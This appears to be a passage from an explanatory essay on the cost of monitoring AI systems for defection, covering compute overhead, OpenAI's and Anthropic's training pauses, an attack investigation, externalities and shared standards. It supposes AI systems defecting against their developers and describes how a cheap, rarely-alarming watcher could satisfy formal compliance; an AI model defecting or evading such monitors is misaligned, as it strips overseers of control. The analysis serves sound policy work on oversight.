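AI developers can also reverse these measures more quickly than rulers can. A ruler who has kept his officers apart for years cannot make them fight well together in a week, while a developer can reconnect two AI systems in an afternoon. But this also makes it tempting to drop the safeguards when a deadline approaches.

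### Who pays when rivals do not

OpenAI says it will not pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers, so for now the company and its investors bear it. If monitoring everything its models do requires 20 percent more computing power, a developer gets 100 units of work from computing power that would give a rival without monitoring 120. If the developer monitors only a quarter of its computing, the rival's advantage shrinks to about 5 percent.

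Delay could matter more than computing costs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A two-week pause would use up nearly a quarter of a developer's two-month lead. The Next Web contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's claim, days earlier, that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

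Skipping the watchers does not always save money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That excludes the cost of the pause and the security work. Preventing even one such incident may recover a good part of what better monitoring costs.

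Developers have too little incentive to pay for monitoring because much of the harm from AI defection would fall on others. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents expected losses of $10 million to the developer and $90 million to everyone else. The monitoring is worth having overall, but the developer is $10 million better off without it. A ruler has a stronger incentive to pay for his guard because he is the plotters' target.

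Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on common standards, to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down within one company, which it can decide alone, and slowing down across the industry, which requires verifiable coordination. Rules that applied to every developer would remove most of the advantage of operating without watchers. But a developer could formally comply by using a cheap watcher that rarely raises an alarm and misses nearly everything, so inspectors would have to check what share of the work each developer monitors and how many staged attacks reach a human reviewer.
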